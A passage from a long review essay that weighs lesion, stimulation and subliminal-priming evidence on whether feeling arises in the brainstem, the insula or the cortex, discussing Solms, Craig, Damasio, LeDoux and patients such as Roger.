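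In the 1940s Giuseppe Moruzzi and Horace Magoun showed that electrically stimulating the core of a cat's brainstem could put the whole cortex into a waking state, and that destroying the same region could leave an animal comatose. This region, now called the reticular activating system, is a loose network of cell groups that act on the thalamus and cortex through several chemicals. Studies of people with brain injuries have found that damage there is especially likely to cause coma. Coppola also cites an animal experiment in which extensive damage to the thalamus did not cause unconsciousness, but complete destruction of the parabrachial area and neighbouring brainstem tissue, together with the basal forebrain, did.

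Solms writes that damage to "just two cubic millimetres" of this tissue reliably abolishes consciousness, citing a 2016 study by Fischer and colleagues. The figure seems to be the size of the area where coma-causing injuries overlapped, and the injuries themselves could be larger. The overlap suggests that one small site matters far more than its surroundings, but it doesn't show that destroying only that much tissue would reliably cause coma.

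We also can't infer much from the size of the site about whether it generates experience. Solms relies on the rule from behavioural neuroscience that removing a structure must abolish any function located in it. He says the cortex fails this test for consciousness and the brainstem passes. But a structure can pass without generating consciousness. The heart passes, for example, because people lose consciousness within seconds when it stops.

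Injuries to the periaqueductal grey may be more informative, because Solms thinks this region makes being awake feel good or bad. *When does consciousness arise?* (Sal-Sarria, Solms and Turnbull, 2026) reports that extensive damage to both sides of the region removes nearly every behavioural sign of consciousness in several mammals. More limited damage leaves the animal awake but without emotional expression, with what one group of researchers called an "affective blank stare". This fits the idea that the region generates feeling, but it also fits the idea that the region only organises emotional behaviour, because an animal that could still feel but not show it would have the same blank stare.

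### Stimulating the deep brain

Researchers can use electrical current to activate a brain region rather than destroy it. In the 1950s the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to deliver current to certain deep sites in their own brains. Animals work to turn off the current at other sites, including parts of the periaqueductal grey. Current on the upper outer side of the periaqueductal grey typically makes an animal flee or cry out, while current on the lower outer side makes it freeze. Merker writes that stimulating the midbrain and the region just above it tends to produce whole, natural-looking behaviours, whereas stimulating higher or lower in the brain more often produces fragments of behaviour.

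An animal's choices are better evidence of feeling than its expressions. A current could produce a snarl just by activating the facial muscles, but a rat that learns to avoid a place where the current comes on must have registered the current as bad in some way. This doesn't settle whether the rat also *feels* bad, which is the question Pober raises about unfelt affect.

Human patients can report what they feel when part of their brain is stimulated. Coppola lists cases in which stimulating the nucleus accumbens, a reward centre below the cortex, gave extreme pleasure, and stimulating the hypothalamus produced complex negative emotions. In one patient, stimulating the substantia nigra, a cell group in the midbrain, brought on severe depression. Solms describes a similar case in which a person with no psychiatric illness suddenly became suicidally depressed. By contrast, in a review of 1,537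 stimulations of the cortex in 67 patients, people rarely reported any change when the current was applied to the prefrontal cortex or the rear midline cortex, two regions that many theories of consciousness emphasise. Stimulating sensory areas produced changes much more readily.

These cases make it very likely that deep regions can cause intense feelings. They don't show where the feelings arise, because all of these patients also had a cortex. Signals from the substantia nigra travel to many other regions, and the current can spread. *Thalamus and consciousness*, a systematic review from 2025, describes the same difficulty with two neighbouring groups of cells in the thalamus. Stimulating either group seems to increase arousal, but they are so close together that researchers can't be sure which one is responsible.

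A person with no cortex couldn't tell us what stimulation of their midbrain felt like. The closest anyone could get in the 1970s was an experiment by Joseph Huston and Alexander Borbély, who removed the forebrain of rats down to the thalamus. The rats still learned to repeat simple movements that were rewarded with electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus, so rewards can reinforce behavior without a cortex. This is a serious problem for the view that an animal needs a cortex to value anything, but it leaves open whether the rats enjoyed the stimulation.

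### Generating or enabling?

Koch holds that the brainstem nuclei he calls enablers contribute no content of their own to experience. *Neuropsychology of Consciousness*, a historical review, recalls an older version of this idea, which compared the reticular activating system to the janitors who warm up a university's classrooms. The review rejects the comparison, partly because the system has turned out to be several systems that use different chemicals and affect the cortex in different ways. That counts against a single on-off switch, but several systems could each affect the cortex differently and still contribute no content to experience.

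Solms has a better objection to Koch. He says researchers came to treat the brainstem as regulating the *level* of consciousness only to protect the older theory that the *contents* of consciousness come from the cortex. He thinks arousal has its own content, because it always feels good or bad. He points out that drugs for depression, anxiety and psychosis act on chemicals that brainstem nuclei produce. But those nuclei release the chemicals throughout the brain, including in the cortex, so the drugs could be changing feelings that arise in the cortex.

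Penfield and Jasper took a position between Koch's and Solms's. They thought that the upper brainstem supplied an essential part of consciousness but could not function independently of the cortex, so feeling would depend on the two working together. All three positions predict that brainstem damage will cause coma, and all three can explain why brainstem stimulation changes how people feel. Their predictions differ only for a creature with no working cortex. Solms expects it to feel, while the other two views imply that it will not. The coma and stimulation studies therefore can't decide the issue, and the case for a feeling brainstem depends on how people interpret the animals and the children.

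Recent reviews differ along the same lines. Sal-Sarria and colleagues conclude that the reticular activating system and the periaqueductal grey together appear to be enough for elementary feeling. Their evidence from hydranencephaly comes from Shewmon and Merker, so it adds no new cases. They also argue that because these structures mature well before the cortex, a fetus may begin to feel in the last three months of pregnancy. But a fetus at that stage does have a cortex, though an immature one. Connections between the thalamus and the cortex are already forming by then, and bursts of electrical activity linked to them appear from about 24 weeks.

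*Different diseases, same circuits*, a November 2025 review of disorders of consciousness, is closer to Penfield and Jasper's position. It describes the content and quality of experience as depending on interactions between subcortical structures and broad cortical networks. Coppola is closer to Solms, but more tentative. He thinks behaviour points to a basic form of experience without the cortex, but warns that the animals could be "zombies" that behave as they do without experiencing anything.

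Direct recordings might help to decide between the positions, but researchers have made few. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a review from July 2026, covers one study that recorded from the thalamus while people looked at barely visible faces. A distinct electrical response appeared when they said they had seen the face. This suggests that structures below the cortex take part in conscious perception as it happens, as well as keeping the person awake. A similar recording from the periaqueductal grey while someone's pain or air hunger rose and fell would be more relevant to feeling, though it too would come from a person with a cortex.

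Solms would gain little from the double dissociation he claims to have found. The children might have feeling without perception, if they feel pain but can't tell where it is. The nearest candidates for perception without feeling are animals that stay awake but show no emotion after limited damage to the periaqueductal grey. If those animals still consciously saw their surroundings, the double dissociation would be complete, but his claim that conscious perception depends on feeling would be false. He therefore has to say that they experience nothing at all, and nobody has found a way to check this.

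## Does feeling depend on the insula?

The neuroanatomist Bud Craig thought human feeling depends on the cortex, especially the front of the insula. Like Damasio and Solms, he believed awareness grows out of the regulation of the body. But he also believed it requires a nerve pathway that only primates have in full. If he was right, feelings of bodily need could underlie all human experience and still have evolved late.

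### From the spinal cord to the felt self

The pathway carries signals from thin nerve fibres through lamina I of the spinal cord. In primates, it continues through the thalamus to the upper rear part of the insula. Craig (2009), in *How do you feel--now?*, describes the result as a map of the whole body's condition, with separate places for many distinct bodily feelings.

Two further maps build on this one. In the middle of the insula, the bodily signals combine with reward signals and emotionally important sights and sounds. At the front, they combine with the person's motives, social situation and thoughts. Craig calls the final product a "global emotional moment". It represents everything the person feels at one instant, and he regards it as the felt self. A series of these moments would give someone the sense of continuing through time. In an emergency the moments would fill up faster,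 which he thinks could explain why time seems to slow down.

Craig's best evidence for this progression came from a PET study of cooling. Activity at the rear of the insula correlated with the temperature of the stimulus, while activity further forward, most strongly at the front of the right insula, correlated with people's ratings of how cool it felt. Another group found a similar split for painful heat, with activity at the rear correlating with the intensity of the heat and activity at the front with people's judgement of the pain. When volunteers knew that a loved one was in pain, the front became active but the rear did not.

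These results suggest that activity in the front of the insula matches what people feel more closely than activity in the rear does. But the front also becomes active when people feel thirst, air hunger, romantic love, disbelief or indignation, when they notice a mistimed note in a familiar tune, and when they almost remember a word. Craig argued that no other region is active in all these tasks, and that awareness is the only thing the tasks have in common. However, they also all involve something that matters to the person or demands effort. A region that responded to importance would show much the same pattern, whether or not it produced any experience.

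One experiment comes closer to isolating awareness. Volunteers had to look away from a signal on a screen, and sometimes their eyes went the wrong way without their noticing. The front of the insula was more active during errors they noticed than during errors they missed, but areas near the cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, didn't show this difference. However, noticing an error also produces a stronger bodily reaction, and fMRI is too slow to show whether the activity came before or after the awareness. Craig acknowledges that his model doesn't explain how a feeling is constructed.

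### Animals without the pathway

According to Craig, cats and dogs have only a primitive counterpart of the lamina I pathway, and rats and lizards apparently have none. He thought that even macaque monkeys, which have the pathway, have no equivalent of the front part of the human insula. He also suggested that von Economo neurons, which are large, spindle-shaped cells, might provide a fast link between the insula and the cingulate cortex. When he wrote, researchers had found these cells in humans, other great apes, elephants and whales but not in macaques. Henry Evrard and his colleagues found them in macaques in 2012, so the cells no longer distinguish humans from macaques as sharply as they once seemed to.

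If awareness requires these structures, a suffocating rat struggles for air without feeling anything. Craig thought the cingulate cortex could produce this kind of emotional behaviour without the insula. But he wrote only that animals without the structures are not aware "in the same way that we are", and that the question of sentience in cats and dogs was unresolved.

Part of Craig's case against cats and dogs was that they don't recognise themselves in a mirror. But he regarded passing the mirror test as sufficient evidence of self-awareness, not a requirement for it, so failing the test shouldn't count for much. An animal might also feel thirsty without any idea that it exists. Craig largely ruled this out, because he held that an organism has to experience its own existence before it can experience anything else. Denton, Panksepp and Solms would say that the thirst is the animal's first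 experience of its own existence, and that it needs no further representation of a self. We can't settle this disagreement from anatomy, but we can at least learn whether human feeling needs the insula by studying people who have lost it.

### Patient B

At 48, a man known as Patient B developed herpes simplex encephalitis, a viral infection that can destroy large areas of the brain. It destroyed his insula on both sides. Damasio, Damasio and Tranel (2013), in *Persistence of Feelings and Sentience after Bilateral Damage of the Insula*, reported that all aspects of feeling were nevertheless intact. According to Damasio and Carvalho, the feelings that survive such damage include:

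- pain, pleasure, itch and tickle
- hunger, thirst, and the sensation of a full bladder or bowel
- happiness, sadness, apprehension and irritation
- caring and compassion

Damasio and Carvalho add that feelings seem to dominate the minds of such patients, whose main concern is often their immediate comfort. Craig's theory would lead us to expect nearly the opposite.

Solms and Panksepp quote an interview, presented by Damasio, with a patient whose insula they say was completely gone on both sides. Asked to suppose that his mind was someone else's, the man replied, "When was the transplant, I mean, the brain transplant?" The joke shows that he understood the question and had a firm view of whose mind it was, but it is weaker evidence about whether he felt hungry or sore.

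### Roger and the ice water

The most careful measurements come from another man, called Roger in some papers and R in others. Herpes encephalitis damaged his brain in 1980, when he was 28. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2015) reports that he lost 90 per cent of his insula, 99 per cent of his anterior cingulate cortex and all of his amygdala. His brainstem and thalamus are largely intact. He can't smell, taste or form lasting new memories, but his intelligence is in the normal range.

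Feinstein and colleagues tested his response to pain when he was 55. On each of four days, they put one of his hands in warm water and later in circulating water at 0 °C. A curtain hid the tank, and nobody told him which temperature to expect. The researchers asked him to keep his hand in for as long as he could. He moved a slider continuously to rate either how strong the pain was or how unpleasant it was. Because he had amnesia, they repeated the instructions every 30 seconds.

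In the ice water, his ratings reached the top of the scale on three days and 8.7 out of 10 on the fourth. In the warm water they stayed at or near zero. He kept his hand in the ice water for an average of 87 seconds, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men who took the same test in an earlier study. On his quickest day he gave up after 37 seconds, when 90 per cent of those men still had their hands in. His heart rate rose. An expert who watched silent clips without knowing the water temperature saw signs of pain in his face 36 per cent of the time in the ice water and never in the warm water.

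He could also explain the difference between pain and distress. He has diabetes, and he said that pricking his finger for a blood test is painful but doesn't bother him much, because he has to do it.

Feinstein and colleagues suggest that Roger's pain was sometimes excessive because the missing regions normally dampen pain. That is possible, but the comparison with healthy men is weak. Those men were 29 years old on average, and Roger has also lost much of the inner frontal lobe, which could make someone shout and give up sooner without feeling more pain. When his face did show pain, the expression was about as intense as in the healthy men. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that Roger feels pain than that he feels more pain than other people.

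The result also bears on Denton's thirst scans, in which the cingulate cortex was a leading candidate for the source of the feeling. Roger can still suffer even though he lacks nearly all of the front part of this region. But the activity that tracked thirst most closely was in the rear part, which still works in Roger, and the ice water tested pain, not thirst.

### Does Roger have a felt self?

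Craig's theory is about the self as much as about pain, so Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues (2012) gave Roger the mirror test in *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula*. An experimenter marked Roger's nose with black eye shadow while pretending to brush something off it. Fifteen minutes later, Roger looked in the mirror, wiped off the mark and wondered aloud how it had got there.

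He also picked himself out of ordinary photographs without a mistake on two consecutive days, even in pictures taken long after his amnesia began. When the experimenters cropped the photographs to show only the face, he recognised himself in 8 of 16, though he never mistook anyone else for himself. In another test, he and an experimenter each tickled six parts of his body. He felt the experimenter's tickling more than his own on every part except the knees, where he felt nothing either time. Most people also feel more when someone else tickles them, because the brain predicts the touch when they tickle themselves.

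These tests measure abilities that might not require feeling. A machine could match photographs, for example. But Craig accepted the mirror test as sufficient evidence of a felt self, so by his standard Roger has one. One of the researchers said in the University of Iowa's *New study points to a complex, diffuse patchwork of brain pathways* that earlier research implied "this man should be a zombie".

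### Spared tissue and rewired brains

The remaining tenth of Roger's insula is all on the left. Philippi and colleagues estimate that he has 27 per cent of the left insula's front part and 12 per cent of its rear part, though most of this tissue looks abnormal in scans. They found no sign that activity in one healthier-looking patch rose and fell with activity in its usual partner regions, but the check was rough because it used scans from a finger-tapping task instead of scans at rest. Patient B is the better case on this point because he had no insula left. A defender of Craig could still point to the frontal operculum, the fold of cortex next to the front of the insula. Craig included it in his hypothesis, and the percentages for Roger leave it out.

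Roger's brain also had 27 years to reorganise before the pain study. Feinstein and colleagues think it probably did, since animals need pain so badly that other regions might take over the insula's role. They argue that if other regions can do this, the insula was never necessary. This is correct if "necessary" means that no other tissue could ever do the job. But the insula might still produce the unpleasantness of pain in an ordinary brain, just as a right-handed person writes with the right hand but could learn to use the left after losing it.

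People with asymbolia for pain, a rare condition, can tell that a stimulus is painful but aren't distressed by it. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain*, a review, counts about 30 reported cases. The neurologist Norman Geschwind proposed that damage to the rear of the insula could disconnect the areas that sense pain from the amygdala, so that the pain no longer upsets the person. In 1988 Berthier and his colleagues described six patients with the condition, all with stroke damage that included the insula on one side.

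They tested the patients soon after their strokes. So losing part of the insula may take the distress out of pain at first, and other regions may later restore it. But the strokes often extended into neighbouring cortex, and Feinstein and colleagues say that nobody has replicated the finding for the insula. Someone who had just lost the insula on both sides would give a better test, but anyone whose encephalitis had just destroyed it would hardly be well enough to do the experiment.

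In 2009, before the studies of Patient B's feelings and Roger's pain appeared, Craig anticipated another objection: a loss of emotional awareness is hard to show in adults, because their habits of behaviour are well established. Roger might still say "ow" when hurt, out of habit, without feeling pain. But habit doesn't explain how he could move a slider to match the temperature of water that he couldn't see. Something in his brain registered the cold as bad, and a sceptic would have to say that he was wrong about *feeling* it. They would also have to doubt the ratings in Craig's cooling study, which were the reason for linking the front of the insula with feeling in the first place.

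Roger and R are the same man, so the main evidence comes from two people. One clear case of a person who feels pain without an insula is still enough to refute the claim that all human feeling requires one, though learning what the insula usually contributes would take many more patients.

### What changes when the insula is damaged

Studies of less extensive damage show that the insula does affect feeling. In *Disentangling interoception*, Couto, Adolfi and colleagues (2015) tested a woman who had lost her whole right insula in a stroke. She was worse at detecting her own heartbeat than seven healthy women and five people with damage elsewhere in the brain. Another woman, whose stroke had damaged the nerve fibres beneath the insula, had trouble with taste, smell and pain instead. One patient of each kind is weak evidence that heartbeat signals travel separately from those for taste, smell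 and pain, but the results fit the idea that the insula handles signals from inside the body.

Roger has lost both his insula and his cingulate cortex, yet he could feel his heartbeat, which seems to contradict the idea that this feeling depends on the insula. In 2009, however, Sahib Khalsa and his colleagues used a drug to make his heart beat harder, then numbed the skin of his chest where he felt it most. He largely lost the sensation, while healthy volunteers did not. Apparently he had been feeling his heart beat against his chest by touch. The pathway that carries signals from the heart itself does seem to depend on the insula or the cingulate cortex. This is the best evidence that the insula is necessary for a particular bodily feeling, although it concerns the pathway and not the capacity to feel.

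Other feelings become weaker or less precise. Damage to one side of the insula makes people worse at telling temperatures apart, and strokes on the right can make gentle touch less pleasant. In *The Insula and Evaluative Processes*, people with insula damage looked at pleasant and unpleasant pictures. They still distinguished good from bad, but compared with people who had damage elsewhere, they found both kinds of picture less arousing and rated the pleasant ones as less good and the unpleasant ones as less bad.

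Insula damage may also weaken cravings. In 2007, Nasir Naqvi and his colleagues found that smokers with insula damage were much more likely than smokers with other brain damage to quit easily and lose the urge to smoke. This urge is a learned need, and it may depend on the insula more than thirst or hunger does, since Patient B kept both.

Pain, by contrast, sometimes gets worse after the insula is damaged. Damage to the rear insula and nearby cortex can cause severe, lasting pain with no injury to the body. In *Roles of the insular cortex in the modulation of pain*, two people with extensive insula damage could still judge painful heat, even though a scanner detected no activity in the insula. Feinstein and colleagues note that these patients rated their pain higher than usual and had much more activity in the part of the cortex that handles touch. The study suggests that the insula helps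 other areas use what a person already knows when processing a new sensation. If so, losing it could make it harder to interpret pain in light of that knowledge.

Surgeons have also cut the anterior cingulate cortex to relieve chronic pain. Early reports described patients who still felt their pain but were less distressed by it. Those studies had poor controls, and when two later teams measured single patients' responses to painful heat or cold, the patients rated the pain as more intense and more unpleasant than before surgery. *The perspectives of mapping and monitoring of the sense of self*, a 2021 review, links insula damage, including surgical damage, to changes in mood, empathy and personality, some serious enough to end marriages. Researchers can easily miss these changes if they only ask patients in the laboratory whether something hurts.

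Craig relied most on evidence from frontotemporal dementia, in which patients can lose awareness of their own emotions and other people's. This loss is associated with the death of von Economo neurons in the insula and cingulate cortex. But the disease also damages other parts of the frontal and temporal lobes and gets worse over time, so it is hard to attribute the loss to those cells alone. Roger has lost nearly all of his insula and cingulate cortex but still has many of the abilities that these patients lose.

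### Stimulation and seizures

Activating the insula can also produce feelings. Wilder Penfield found that stimulating it with electrical current gave patients sensations in the gut, and later surgeons have produced warmth, tingling and pain, mostly by stimulating the rear of the insula. The neurologist Fabienne Picard has studied people whose epileptic seizures begin with intense bliss and a sense of certainty. In a few patients, stimulating the front of the insula has brought on a similar state.

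Like stimulation of the deep brain, these cases show that activity in a region can cause a feeling, but not that the feeling arises there. As Craig himself describes, the insula sends signals down to the parabrachial nuclei in the brainstem, so a current in the insula could produce bliss or nausea by acting on those nuclei.

### What could replace the insula?

Damasio and colleagues propose that feeling arises first below the cortex and that the cortex then repeats it in more detail. The brainstem would provide basic pain or hunger, while the insula would help a person locate the feeling, compare it with others and take it into account when making decisions or imagining the future. This fits most of the lesion evidence and explains why patients without an insula can still feel pain, and why those with partial damage often feel things less precisely or less strongly.

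But the patients don't show that the brainstem produces feeling. Feinstein and colleagues tried to find out which regions were active when Roger was in pain, but he couldn't keep still in the scanner. They name several regions besides the brainstem and thalamus that could be responsible, including the touch areas of his cortex and a strip of tissue just above the lost cingulate cortex. So his pain could still depend on cortex.

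Damasio and Carvalho reply that damage to the touch areas has little effect on the sense of pain or temperature, and that people and monkeys with extensive damage to those areas on both sides of the brain still show clear signs of feeling. However, none of them had lost those areas completely, and they still had other cortex. If several parts of the cortex can each support pain, a person could lose any one of them and still feel it. Solms and Panksepp accept that the evidence from the man in Damasio's interview refutes only the version of the cortical theory that relies on the insula. To address the rest of the cortex, they cite animals that have lost all of it, but these animals can't report pain in words as Roger could.

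## Are there unconscious feelings?

When Roger held his hand in ice water, he rated the pain at or near the top of the scale. It would be odd to add that he might have been in severe pain without feeling it. Solms bases his answer to the hard problem on this oddity. In papers from 2019 and 2021, Solms argues roughly as follows:

1. The brain can perceive, remember and learn without any experience.
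2. An explanation of how it does these things therefore leaves open why experience sometimes accompanies them.
3. A feeling that nobody feels is a contradiction.
4. An explanation of how the brain produces feelings therefore leaves no such question open.
5. Feeling is the basic form of experience, and the other forms depend on it.
6. Anyone who explains feeling has therefore explained the basis of all experience.

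The first premise comes from the psychologist John Kihlstrom, who reviewed evidence that people can perceive and learn things without being aware of them. The second comes from Chalmers, who asked why the brain's information-processing doesn't all go on "in the dark". Solms thinks this is a reasonable question about vision but a "perverse" one about affect. In the abstract of his talk *A New Approach to the Hard Problem of Consciousness* (World Wide), he calls affective feeling "conscious by definition".

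### What the word guarantees

By definition, the sun causes sunburn. But a doctor who explains how inflamed skin turns red hasn't explained where the light came from, because a sunlamp can set off the same process.

"Feeling" may work in the same way. Calling a state a feeling implies that someone is conscious of it. But Solms thinks the word names a process in which the brain ranks the body's needs and adjusts its confidence in its plans, and such a process could, as described, be unconscious. To get from the third step to the fourth, he needs evidence that this process never happens without experience.

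The contrast between vision and feeling also depends on a choice of words. "Vision" can mean the processing of light or the experience of seeing, and Solms means the processing when he says that vision can be unconscious. An unconscious experience of seeing would be as contradictory as an unfelt feeling. A fair comparison would set the processing of light beside the processing of what is good or bad for the body, and no definition rules out unconscious processing of that kind either.

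Solms accepts part of this. In 2026, he and his colleagues wrote that some affective functions need not involve consciousness, and they limited their claim to "the affective function of feeling". His theory also allows for unfelt valence, because he thinks automatic regulation registers some states as better for the organism than others without any feeling. According to ECOM Research Group's *Kinds of Consciousness* (2024), many philosophers expect a good theory of valence to leave room for unconscious valenced states.

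Solms denies that he is only making a point about words. He says that the activity of the reticular activating system, which the cortex needs to support experience, is itself "intrinsically conscious". But that is his interpretation of the evidence from coma, deep brain stimulation and children without a cortex, and Koch interprets much the same evidence differently. Solms's view depends on whether he is right about the brainstem, and the definition adds no support to it.

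SelfAwarePatterns' blog post *The dual nature of affects* points out a similar ambiguity in "affect", which a dictionary defines both as the outward signs of an emotion and as the conscious emotion itself. In healthy people the two nearly always occur together, so people who see the signs tend to assume the feeling is there too. The post attributes the signs to the midbrain and the feeling to the forebrain, because some forebrain injuries leave people able to feel pain without minding it. That isn't enough evidence, since losing a function after an injury doesn't show that the injured area produced it. But the warning about the two meanings is useful, particularly for studies of animals and of children who can't speak.

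### Faces too brief to see

Most researchers accept that something a person doesn't notice can cause a feeling. In *Unconscious emotion* (2004), the psychologist Piotr Winkielman and the neuroscientist Kent Berridge make the stronger claim that the affective reaction itself can go unfelt. They add that the systems for basic affective reactions probably evolved before the systems for conscious awareness. If they are right, animals had affective reactions before they could feel them.

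Their best-known evidence comes from *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior* (Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger, 2005). In the first of two experiments, 39 students rated their thirst and then judged whether neutral faces were male or female. Just before each neutral face, another face appeared for 16 milliseconds, too briefly for the students to recognise it. In the eight test trials, these hidden faces were all happy, all neutral or all angry, depending on the group. The students then rated their mood and received a pitcher of an unfamiliar lemon-lime drink, in either order. They could pour and drink as much as they liked, and the experimenters secretly weighed the amounts.

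The hidden faces had a large effect on the thirstiest students. The figures below are estimates for students whose thirst was one standard deviation above average.

| Measure | After angry faces | After neutral faces | After happy faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drink poured | 37 ml | 58 ml | 79 ml |
| Drink consumed | 12 ml | 29 ml | 46 ml |
| Mood, from −5 to 5 | 2.34 | 2.02 | 1.70 |
| Arousal, from −5 to 5 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

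These students drank nearly four times as much after happy faces as after angry ones, yet they didn't report feeling better. Their mood ratings were slightly lower after happy faces, though the difference could easily be chance. Students who weren't thirsty showed no reliable effect. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* suggests that thirst makes the brain's motivational system respond more strongly to a drink, so the reaction to the faces has a stronger response to influence.

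In the second experiment, 29 students took a single sip and said how much they would pay for a can. Those who answered straight away offered an average of 37 cents after happy faces and 19 cents after angry ones. For the thirstiest of them, the estimates were 38 and 10 cents. Thirsty students also said they wanted more of the drink after happy faces, but the faces didn't change how delicious or sweet anyone thought it was. The faces also had no clear effect on mood, as measured by a questionnaire with 20 words such as "excited" and "irritable".

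The groups were small, and the effect appeared only in the first test. Students in both experiments then took a second test with the opposite expressions, which had no significant effect. Winkielman and colleagues suggest that the students had become used to the faces, or that a reaction is hard to reverse once it has formed. Either explanation is possible, but the finding needs a good replication because the second test didn't reproduce it.

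The order of the questions also weakens the price result. Students who rated their mood first showed no change in mood, but they also offered nearly the same price after happy and angry faces (33 and 34 cents). Students who named a price first did show the effect, but they rated their mood only afterwards, when any brief feeling might have passed. So no group showed a change in price together with an immediate report of unchanged mood. The first experiment is better evidence because its mood ratings showed no effect even when students gave them straight after seeing the faces.

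The students probably didn't recognise the hidden faces. When they had to pick which of two faces had just flashed up, they were right 51.6 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 54 per cent in the second, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. The groups were too small to rule out slight awareness, though students who did better on this test were no more affected by the faces.

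It is much less clear that they felt nothing. The experimenters asked about mood, and a drink can become more tempting without anyone's mood improving. In the second experiment, thirsty students said they wanted more of the drink after being shown happy faces. That sounds like a report of a conscious desire, even if they didn't know what had strengthened it.

### Replications and later work

Winkielman and Gogolushko (2018), in *Influence of Suboptimally and Optimally Presented Affective Pictures and Words*, tried a similar experiment on 50 students, showing the faces for either 10 or 200 milliseconds. As before, the students drank more after happy faces than after angry ones, most clearly when they were thirsty. Unlike in 2005, thirst made no difference to how much they poured. This is a partial replication, and it isn't independent because the same laboratory did both studies.

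The students' mood didn't change in 2018 either, even when the faces stayed on the screen long enough to see. This weakens the case for unconscious affect, because the feeling may be too slight, or the scale too coarse, for either visible or hidden smiles to alter the ratings. Winkielman and Gogolushko call any conclusion about "unconscious emotion" from this method tentative, and say that it would take much larger samples to show that the faces have no effect on feeling.

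Other laboratories have used different methods and also found effects of unseen faces. In *Out of Sight but Not Out of Mind*, Anderson, Siegel and colleagues (2012) used continuous flash suppression, in which a rapidly changing pattern shown to one eye keeps a person from seeing what is shown to the other. In four experiments, hidden smiles and scowls changed people's judgements of neutral faces, including how pleasant, trustworthy or competent they seemed. In *Affect of the unconscious*, Almeida, Pajtas and colleagues (2012) report that hidden angry faces altered people's decisions. These results make it more likely that an unseen face can have an affective influence, but they don't show that the person felt nothing.

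Experiments can also miss a change in feeling if they measure only whether people feel better or worse. *Subliminal Affect Valence Words Change Conscious Mood Potency but Not Valence* found that hidden pleasant and unpleasant words changed the "potency" of people's mood, roughly how strong or weak they felt, without making them feel better or worse.

Research on unconscious learning has similar weaknesses. In the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness' *List of Abstracts* (2023), the psychologist Gaetan Mertens criticises studies in which people seem to learn to fear a signal without noticing that it predicts something unpleasant. Some methods let people become partly aware of the connection, some awareness tests are too insensitive to detect this, and small samples and selective publication make the evidence look stronger than it is.

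In a study from the same collection, Răzvan Jurchiș paired strings of letters that followed one complex set of rules with pleasant things, and strings that followed another set with unpleasant things. People later preferred new strings that followed the first set of rules, even when they seemed unaware of the rules. This is better evidence that people can learn what is good or bad without knowing how they learned it, but they may still have felt the preference.

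Doubts about unconscious learning also affect Solms, because his first premise relies on it. The premise can still hold, since he probably needs only some clear cases of unconscious perception. But he can't accept experiments with hidden faces as evidence of unconscious perception and then dismiss the same kind of experiment when it seems to show unconscious affect.

The drink experiments also test Solms's theory fairly directly. A thirsty person deciding how much of an unfamiliar drink to pour has a pressing need and a free choice, and Solms expects value to be felt under those conditions. If the value of the drink changed and nobody felt the change, then feeling isn't necessary even then. Solms could reasonably reply that the students felt their thirst, and that the faces only biased what they did about it. But this reply makes his view hard to test, because he can call any unfelt influence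 a bias or a need instead of a feeling.

### "Liking" without a forebrain

Berridge puts "liking" in quotation marks when he means an animal's positive reaction to something such as a sweet taste. Rats, for example, lick their lips when they taste sugar but gape and shake their heads when they taste something bitter. Paul and colleagues explain that the quotation marks leave open whether the animal feels any pleasure.

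In the 1970s Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren cut through rats' brains just above the midbrain, which disconnected the forebrain from everything below it. These rats no longer fed themselves, but when the experimenters put sweet or bitter liquids in their mouths, they reacted much as intact rats do. They also accepted sugar solution when short of food and rejected it when full, so the reaction still depended on the state of the body. Unlike intact rats, they didn't learn to avoid a taste that had come before an illness.

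Anyone who thinks feeling requires the forebrain will take this as a clear case of unfelt "liking". But the cut leaves most of the midbrain in place, including the periaqueductal grey, so Panksepp and Solms can say the rats still enjoyed the sugar. A lower cut that also disconnected the periaqueductal grey would be a better test of their view. If the lip-licking survived, Solms would have to accept that an animal can show the signs of enjoying a taste, and adjust them to its needs, without feeling any pleasure.

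### LeDoux's survival circuits

LeDoux thinks that much of what people call emotion in animals could happen without feeling. He objects to describing a frightened-looking rat as afraid, because "fear" suggests an experience like a human's. He prefers to say that a "survival circuit" has detected a threat and made the rat freeze, while its heart speeds up and its stress hormones rise. People have similar circuits, but he thinks these don't produce fear by themselves. On his view, a person feels afraid when the cortex, especially the prefrontal cortex, forms a higher-order representation of the person as in danger.

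LeDoux's account reverses the order of the affect-first view. In an address to the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness, he divided human existence into four realms, each going beyond the one before it: biological, neurobiological, cognitive and conscious. Animals could therefore have defended themselves for hundreds of millions of years before any of them felt afraid.

Everyday experience gives LeDoux some support. A reader of the blog SelfAwarePatterns described avoiding a serious car crash with a complicated manoeuvre and feeling afraid only afterwards. Solms can answer that an experienced driver has ready-made responses, and that his theory is about situations in which those are not enough. The driver might also have briefly felt afraid and forgotten it.

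Panksepp's reply relied on evidence from deep brain stimulation, which can change both how animals behave and what people say they feel. He thought it would be a strange coincidence if the circuits that organise fearful behaviour had nothing to do with the feeling of fear.

LeDoux can accept that the circuits contribute to feelings by sending signals that the cortex uses to construct them. He can also say that an animal can learn from reward and punishment without feeling either. The stimulation studies fit this view too, because the people who reported emotions all had a cortex.

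Solms replies that people who have lost the prefrontal lobes to brain damage still have feelings, and may even have stronger ones. He bases the second claim partly on Phineas Gage, the railway worker whose personality changed in 1848 after an iron bar went through the front of his head. But someone who swears and loses his temper more often may have less control over what he shows, rather than stronger feelings. Patients who can still *report* their feelings after losing the prefrontal cortex are a bigger problem for LeDoux. He could say that other parts of the cortex form the necessary representation, but then his theory would be much less tied to a particular part of the brain.

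The positive evidence for LeDoux's view is also disputed. In some experiments, people do equally well at a visual task whether or not they are aware of what they see, but part of the prefrontal cortex is more active when they are aware. Paul and colleagues note that researchers disagree about how consistent this finding is and what it means. The finding is also about vision, and someone who thinks feeling is different from vision won't accept that it applies to fear.

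### The zombie objection

Even if every human feeling came with one particular mechanism, we could still ask whether there might be an "affective zombie", a creature that has the mechanism but feels nothing. According to Solms and colleagues, the philosopher Thomas Nagel accepts that such a zombie is logically impossible.

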